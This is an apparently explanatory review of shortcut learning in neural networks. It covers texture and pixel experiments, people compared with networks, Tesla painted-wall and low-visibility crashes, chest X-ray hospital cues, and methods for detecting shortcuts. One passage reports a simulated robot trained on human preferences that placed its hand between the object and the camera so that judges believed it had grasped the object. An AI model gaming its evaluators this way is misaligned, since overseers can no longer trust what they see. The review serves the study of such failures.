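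These networks therefore easily learned some of the information that people ignore. The researchers traced part of the problem to fine detail in the images. They replaced the first layer of one network with fixed edge-detecting filters modelled on cells in the visual cortex. The network then relied much less on the pixel, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from about 95 to about 70 per cent. A misleading cue that passed through the filters could still become a shortcut, so the filters do not give a network a preference for shape.

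Learning the right feature first did not stop a network from relying on the shortcut. Malhotra and colleagues trained a network on ordinary photographs until it was about 90 per cent accurate, then continued training it on photographs with the added pixel. Afterwards, its accuracy was zero when the pixel indicated another category and near chance when there was no pixel. When only 90 per cent of the training photographs had the pixel, a network reached about 70 per cent accuracy on photographs without it, so even occasional exceptions helped.

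Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether making a shortcut unreliable early in training lastingly protects a network from relying on it. They laid a faint texture over each CIFAR-10 photograph and varied how often it matched the object's category. They trained two convolutional networks on these pictures first, then on pictures in which the texture was a strong shortcut. The table shows the networks' answers, in per cent, when object and texture indicated different categories. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

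| Texture matched the category in early training | Correct before shortcut training | Followed texture before shortcut training | Correct after one epoch of it | Followed texture after one epoch of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of pictures | 30.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 82.7 |
| 25% | 24.3 | 29.0 | 1.7 | 94.1 |
| 50% | 15.4 | 55.8 | 0.6 | 98.1 |
| 75% | 8.8 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 99.4 |

With ten categories, the texture would match in 10 per cent of pictures by chance, so in the first row it was initially uninformative. These networks relied on texture least, but one epoch of shortcut training removed most of that benefit. After 48 epochs, every network followed the texture in every conflict.

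The benefit lasted longer in a simpler task with handwritten digits. In early training, the texture matched the digit 25 per cent of the time for one small convolutional network and 75 per cent of the time for another. After one epoch of shortcut training, the first network was right in 63 per cent of cases where texture and digit conflicted, and the second in 12.5 per cent. Early training can therefore delay a shortcut, but the length of the delay depends on the task and perhaps on the network.

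Training only the last stage of a network can also create a shortcut. Park and colleagues fitted new classifiers to several networks that other developers had trained, leaving the networks' internal features unchanged. When the texture matched the category only at chance level during fitting, the classifiers were right in 57 per cent of conflicts. When it always matched, they were right in 11 per cent. Degrading the pictures while the texture still always matched lowered their accuracy in conflicts to 6 per cent, so degrading a picture does not have the same effect as making its misleading cue less predictive.

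In other cases, the network's internal features also change. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) trained pairs of networks in parallel, exposing some groups of layers to pictures with a shortcut and others to clean pictures. Shallow layers contributed mostly by adding information about the shortcut, and deep layers mostly by losing information about the core feature. No single group of layers accounted for the whole effect.

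### The same categories for people and networks

In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) compared people and networks by teaching both the same new categories. Each picture showed five straight segments made of small coloured patches. The segments formed one of five shapes, and each shape belonged to one category. A second feature also identified the category. Depending on the experiment, it was the location and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

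Each experiment had 25 participants, who saw 300 training pictures for one second each and learned the right answer after every guess. Some test pictures had only the shape, some had only the second feature, and in some the two conflicted. The main network was ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet and then on 2,000 of the new pictures. The researchers also built an ideal observer that had no preference for any feature and learned from the same kind of examples.

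When shape and a second feature both always identified the category, the ideal observer learned both. People learned shape and ignored the second feature, whether it was the patch, the segment colour or the patch size. With only the second feature to go on, their average accuracy was between 20 and 24 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. ResNet-50 relied mainly on the second feature, although in most cases it also learned something about shape.

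The researchers then made shape less predictive by removing it from 20 per cent of the training pictures, while the second feature still identified every category. People continued to rely on shape and showed no sign of learning the patch, segment colour or patch size. ResNet-50 switched almost entirely to the second feature, even when earlier training had encouraged it to use shape and even when the researchers froze all but its last layer. The earlier training was therefore not enough to make the network rely on shape as people did.

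The exception was the colour of the whole figure, which some people did learn. When shape and colour were equally predictive, 12 people relied mainly on shape and 13 on colour. When colour was more predictive, 7 relied on shape and 18 on colour. Predictivity may therefore have influenced people too, although the groups were small and made up of different people. Most people learned only one of the two features, whereas the ideal observer learned both.

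Another experiment tested whether people had missed the other features because shape distracted them. The researchers scattered the segments so that they formed no consistent shape, and taught each feature to a separate group of ten people. Accuracy was 98.7 per cent for the colour of the whole figure and 52.4 per cent for patch size, but only 21.5 per cent for segment colour and 17.5 per cent for the single patch. ResNet-50 learned all four. People still failed with segment colour and the single patch even when the researchers told them which feature to look for, gave them three seconds per picture and offered a larger bonus.

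People in a pilot study could accurately point to where a patch had been, so poor eyesight did not cause these failures. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that the task overloaded people's memory. To learn which segment colour mattered, for example, a person might have to remember five colours from each picture and compare them across many others. A network has no such limit and can go through the same pictures many times. People might also have learned some of these features with more training. The comparison therefore shows what people and networks learn under their usual conditions, but does not isolate a difference in how they see.

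### Present reliability and ease of learning

The experiments on people and on networks examined different stages of learning. They therefore don't establish that people in general weight cues by reliability while networks choose whichever cue is easiest. Ernst and Banks tested people who already knew how to judge height by sight and by touch. In the experiments on shortcuts, networks started without a useful rule, and researchers measured which feature the networks learned.

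The two processes respond to different changes:

| Change | Weighting by present reliability | Selection by ease of learning |
|---|---|---|
| One cue becomes noisier after learning | Its weight falls at once | The learned rule stays the same |
| One cue has a larger scale in training, with the same information | No effect | The network may rely on it more |
| One cue is more predictive in training but harder to extract | It deserves more weight | The learner may never acquire it |

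Both processes can occur in one system. For example, Barua and colleagues' vision-language models relied less on pictures when they were blurred, although training had already determined how the models processed them. A network that does this may still fail to learn a reliable cue when an easier one is present in training.

People also select cues by ease of learning. In the experiments with segments and patches, they ignored features that were more predictive than shape, and some features were too hard for them to learn even when no other cue competed with them. Studies of conditioning support this, since people learn to use an object's location as a cue to its rotation more readily than they learn to use its shape. People and networks differ mainly in which cues they find easy. Overall shape and colour are easier for people because they have a lifetime of seeing objects and a limited memory,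 while a network can readily learn a pattern of noise or a single pixel.

Hermann and Lampinen's results suggest that a developer can assess how available a cue is to a network by testing how easily a linear probe can read it from the network before training. The developer can't judge this by how noticeable the cue looks. The test requires knowing which cues to check, and it has to be repeated when training starts from an existing network, because earlier training changes which features are easy to read.

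## Failures in use, and tests that could have revealed them

In a laboratory study, the researcher chooses the misleading cue and so knows where to look for it. Outside the laboratory, developers often learn that a system relied on a proxy cue only after it has failed, and the evidence may not show which cue it was. Three cases left enough evidence to examine: a simulated robot hand, camera-based driving and the reading of chest X-rays.

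### A hand in front of the object

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgements instead of a programmed score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method, which works as a loop:

1. The robot acts, randomly at first, and a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour.
2. The person picks the clip that comes closer to the goal.
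3. A reward model, which predicts such choices, learns from the answers and scores everything the robot does.
4. A training program adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise that score, and the loop starts again with new clips.

People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the robots did, so training depended on the reward model for the rest.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp in the video. The people judging the video had run into a form of depth ambiguity. Suppose the hand is 0.8 m from the camera and the object is 1 m from the camera, on the same line of sight. Both appear at the same place in the image, and the hand hides part of the object, as it would in a real grasp. With a focal length of 720 pixels, moving the camera 10 cm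 sideways would shift the hand by 90 pixels and the object by 72, revealing the gap between them.

Human judges rewarded the robot for a proxy cue, the overlap of its hand and the object in the picture. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The short animation and description they published are enough to establish that this happened, but they did not report how often the robot did it or how many judges it misled.

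Because the robot was simulated, the true positions of hand and object were available, and checking a few dozen approved clips against them would probably have exposed the error. Testing the reward model on held-back clips would not have exposed it, because the same judges would have labelled those clips from the same camera position.

Training can also make such errors more common. A robot that moves at random will rarely hold its hand on the right line of sight. Once judges have approved a few clips in which it does, training favours similar behaviour, so judges who were accurate on early clips may be much less accurate on later ones.

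### A road painted on a wall

In March 2025, Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, tested a Tesla Model Y against a wall painted to look like the road ahead. The Tesla, which relied on cameras, hit the wall at 40 miles per hour, according to 98.7 The River's *Self-driving Tesla crashes into wall painted to look like a road* (2025). A Lexus with lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, stopped. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v13 passes the 'painted wall test' while FSD v12 fails* (2025) reports that the Lexus passed all six of Rober's tests, including the wall, and the Tesla passed three. The Tesla also failed to detect obstacles in fog and heavy rain, according to OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Vulnerability Exposed in Demonstration Tests* (2025).

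Tesla owners objected that Rober had used Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, instead of the newer Full Self-Driving (FSD). Tesla Oracle, an enthusiast site, added that Rober had not used Autopilot properly. An article on techyes replied that FSD relies on the same cameras. That is a good reply about what the cameras can record, but not about what the software does with the pictures.

A Tesla owner later repeated the test. Version 12 of FSD failed, but a Cybertruck with version 13 stopped just before the wall. The vehicles differed as well as the software, so better hardware may also have helped. The successful run still shows that camera images can contain enough information to detect a painted wall. Retraining showed the same for depth-estimation networks that had been fooled by flat pictures.

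Some of that information comes from movement. Suppose the wall is 30 m ahead and shows a tree painted to look 60 m away. After the car has driven 10 m, the wall is 20 m away and the tree's image has grown by a factor of 30/20 = 1.5. A real tree at 60 m would have grown by only 60/50 = 1.2. At 40 miles per hour, the car covers those 10 m in about 0.6 seconds. It then needs about 20 m to stop under hard braking, which is all the distance left, so the system has to use the difference in growth almost immediately.

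Rober's test shows that one camera-based system failed in one staged scene. It cannot identify which cue the software followed, and because painted walls are so rare, it reveals little about risk on ordinary roads.

### Fog, glare and dust

Official investigators have studied a more common problem, poor visibility. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD after receiving reports of four crashes in such conditions. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of them fatal.

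FSD includes software that should detect when camera visibility deteriorates and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect common conditions such as glare or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents. The agency suspects it does not know of every crash, because limitations in Tesla's data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them.

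These are an agency's findings from an unfinished investigation, and they do not show that FSD relied on a proxy cue. They concern cues that became unreliable without the system detecting the change, or without it doing so in time. Nine crashes alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla in July, asks for the monthly mileage under each driving mode, which would help in calculating one. It also asks how far the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which poor conditions it cannot recognise at all.

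Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes messages in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone. He said no such radar existed at the time, and that adding ordinary radar made a car less safe.

Whether a second sensor helps depends on how the system weights it. Suppose that in clear air a camera estimates the distance to the car ahead with an SD of 1 m and radar with an SD of 2 m, the same SDs as for the two cues to the parked car. The best weights are again 0.8 for the camera and 0.2 for radar. A plain average is again worse than the camera alone, so Musk could be right about a system that weights radar badly. If fog raises the camera's SD to 8 m while radar's stays at 2 m, the combined SD is 1.94 m with the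 best new weights but 6.4 m with the old ones. Radar could therefore have helped a great deal in fog, but only if the software had detected that the camera images were poor, an ability NHTSA is investigating.

Much of the evidence is not public. In its July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Electrek infers from the title that Tesla had evidence of radar's advantages, but the document's contents are unknown and the title is not enough to establish that. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including the one about this document.

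Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn from other crashes. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla blacked out the account of events and the software version in both reports, so outsiders can't tell whether a misread cue stopped the cars. The Dutch regulator approved FSD for supervised use in April 2026 and, at Tesla's request, sealed its safety review.

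### Hospital marks in chest X-rays

Medical imaging offers better evidence about the cue, because researchers can retrain the networks and change the data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They scored each network by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

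The hospital was a strong cue. The records showed pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 per cent of the NIH ones. Given the number of X-rays from each source, about 91.5 per cent of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80 per cent of the other cases came from the NIH. Suppose a rule ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. For a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, the probability that the sources differ and the rule orders the pair correctly is 0.915 × 0.80 ≈ 0.73. In about a quarter of pairs, both X-rays come from the same source, and guessing gets half of those right. The rule therefore has an AUC of about 0.86 without using any information about the lungs.

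Networks could identify the source of an X-ray almost perfectly. One clue was the metal token that radiographers place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right, because hospitals use different tokens. Zech and colleagues resampled the data to make pneumonia either equally common in both sources or much more common in one. The imbalance raised scores on new X-rays from the same sources but not on those from Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the source to predict pneumonia. But the source may not explain the whole drop in Indiana, where patients and record-keeping may also have differed.

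The same problem was more extreme during the COVID-19 pandemic, because many training sets took their positive and negative cases from different places. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found that networks with nearly perfect scores did far worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Markers at the edges of the X-rays and the position of patients' shoulders influenced the networks' output.

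In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to tell from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans, which should have been impossible. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The networks were using traces of other variables, such as where the X-ray came from, and preprocessing the images was not enough to remove them. All of these networks were research models, so the studies show how easily the fault arises but not how many patients it has affected.

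### Why a good score can hide the problem

Suppose that a proxy cue indicates the right answer for 90 per cent of the items in a test. One model gets 92 per cent right whether or not the cue is misleading. A second gets 98 per cent right when the cue agrees with the answer and 38 per cent when it conflicts. The second model's score is

0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 38 = 88.2 + 3.8 = 92 per cent,

so the test cannot tell the models apart. The 10 per cent is realistic, since about one in ten depth questions in EmbSpatial-Bench contradicts the height rule. The table shows what happens when the share of conflicts changes and nothing else does.

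| Share of conflict items | First model's score | Second model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 97.4% |
| 10% | 92% | 92% |
| 50% | 92% | 68% |
| 100% | 92% | 38% |

With few conflicts, the second model looks better, and a developer who picks the highest score will choose it.

Scoring the conflict items separately would quickly distinguish the two models. On 20 such items, the first model would get about 18 right and the second about 8. But to pick out these items, a tester has to know which cue to suspect.

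A developer can at least put an upper limit on the damage from a suspected cue by checking a random sample for conflicts. If 300 items contain none, the true share of conflicts is probably below 1 per cent (with 95 per cent confidence), so even a model that failed on every conflict would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. This limit holds only while the pictures come from the same source, because a new hospital or camera position can make conflicts common.

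### Comparing models that tie

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-back data but differ in ways that matter in use. To test for this, the researchers trained the same network several times, changing only the random starting values, and then gave each copy a stress test, which uses inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Networks trained to detect eye disease in retinal photographs had almost the same scores on the ordinary test, but their scores varied much more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training.

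A wide spread is a warning, but a narrow one is only weak reassurance, because all the copies may have learned the same proxy cue. This is likely when that cue is the most available one. The four depth-estimation networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested all ignored changes in a car's size when nothing else changed, even though the networks differed in design. The method also needs a stress test that breaks the link between the proxy and the answer. Researchers won't set aside pictures from one type of camera, for example, if they haven't thought of the camera as a possible cue.

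Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do not wait for chance to produce different models. Their method trains for disagreement:

1. Give one network two or more final stages, called heads, that share the earlier layers.
2. Train every head to answer the labelled examples correctly.
3. At the same time, penalise the heads for giving statistically related answers to unlabelled pictures from the setting where the system will work. A further penalty stops a head from giving the same answer to everything.
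4. Obtain labels for a few of those pictures, ideally ones on which the heads disagree, and keep the head that does best.

The penalty in the third step is the mutual information between two heads' answers,

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

where p(a, b) is how often one head answers a while the other answers b, and the sum covers every pair of answers. Suppose there are two possible answers and each head gives each one half the time. If the heads always agree, I is log 2, or about 0.69. If they agree on exactly half the pictures, as unrelated heads would, I is zero.

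The method works without anyone naming the proxy cue. In a chest X-ray task, one head might rely on the metal token and another on the lungs, and a few labels from a third hospital would show which head to keep. Lee and colleagues tested the method on tumour detection in Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from five hospitals. The selected head was right about 90 per cent of the time on images from a hospital that had supplied no labelled training data.

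The method needs unlabelled pictures in which the cues conflict. If the token and the lungs always indicate the same answer, a head that follows one gives the same answers as a head that follows the other, and I stays at 0.69. Training can then lower the penalty only by making the heads disagree for some unrelated reason. The problem is milder when conflicts exist but are rare. If the two cues agree on 90 per cent of pictures, heads that each follow one cue perfectly have an I of 0.37. The penalty would fall further if the heads also disagreed on pictures where both cues are right, so training pushes them away from the rules the developer hopes to find.

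### Searching for cues that nobody listed

Some newer methods look for patterns in what affects a single trained model's answers. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara and Manickam, 2026) starts from attribution maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to an output. It builds on earlier methods that compare three models' maps for the same picture. One model performs the task, another predicts the attribute suspected of being a shortcut, and a third performs the task after training to reduce the bias. The comparison separates the first model's evidence into parts that match the shortcut and parts that match the task.

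Achara and Manickam then sort these maps into groups with similar spatial patterns. One group might contain pictures with the shortcut evidence along the lower edge. They applied the method to both convolutional networks and transformers, using five collections that included chest X-rays, Camelyon17 and photographs of skin lesions. The groups differed in their error rates, so a person can begin by inspecting those with the highest rates.

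This can reveal where a shortcut is in the image and whether it takes several forms. But one of the three models has to predict the suspected attribute, so someone must already have identified and labelled it. A map is also less useful for cues that have no specific location. For example, if one hospital's scanner makes every picture slightly brighter, the evidence may cover the whole image and form no distinctive pattern.

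Text allows a wider search because a program can list candidate cues. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method for text classifiers that writes each candidate as an exact rule, such as "the comment contains this word and has fewer than 20 words". The program finds rules that predict the label in the training data. It then edits the matching texts so that the rule no longer applies and measures how much the model's answer changes. The second step is needed because a model may not use a pattern, even one that predicts the label well. For classifiers that label texts as positive or negative, the method found predictive patterns but no evidence that the models used them. It also revealed differences between network designs that the correlations alone did not show.

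The same rules can then sort the training examples into groups for correcting the model. All but one of the correction methods that Delzer and Bender compared required group labels, which record each example's category and whether the proxy cue is present. For example, two categories of patient and a token that is either present or absent make four groups. A cue that varies continuously, such as brightness, has to be split at an arbitrary threshold. On a collection of online comments, *UNMASK* generated groups from its rules without anyone having to record which people the comments mentioned, and these groups worked as well as hand-labelled ones in one standard correction method.

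This kind of search finds only cues that its rules can express. *UNMASK* acknowledges that it cannot find cues based on topic or style, and a rule about pixels could hardly describe a metal token whose position and angle change between X-rays. The edits are also imperfect, because removing a word can change the meaning of a sentence. When several patterns occur together, the program removes them together. If the predicted probability then falls from 0.80 to 0.55, any one pattern contributed at most 0.25 and may have contributed nothing.

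Editing has an advantage over methods that rely on conflicts already in the data, because it creates them. A researcher could copy one hospital's token onto another hospital's X-rays, as van Dijk and de Croon painted shadows under a fridge, and measure the change in the output. This works even if the token and the disease have never disagreed in a real picture, but someone has to suspect the token first. When nobody does, the remaining option is to test the system on correctly labelled pictures from as many new hospitals, cameras and places as possible, which will reveal the problem only if the cue misleads the system in some of them.
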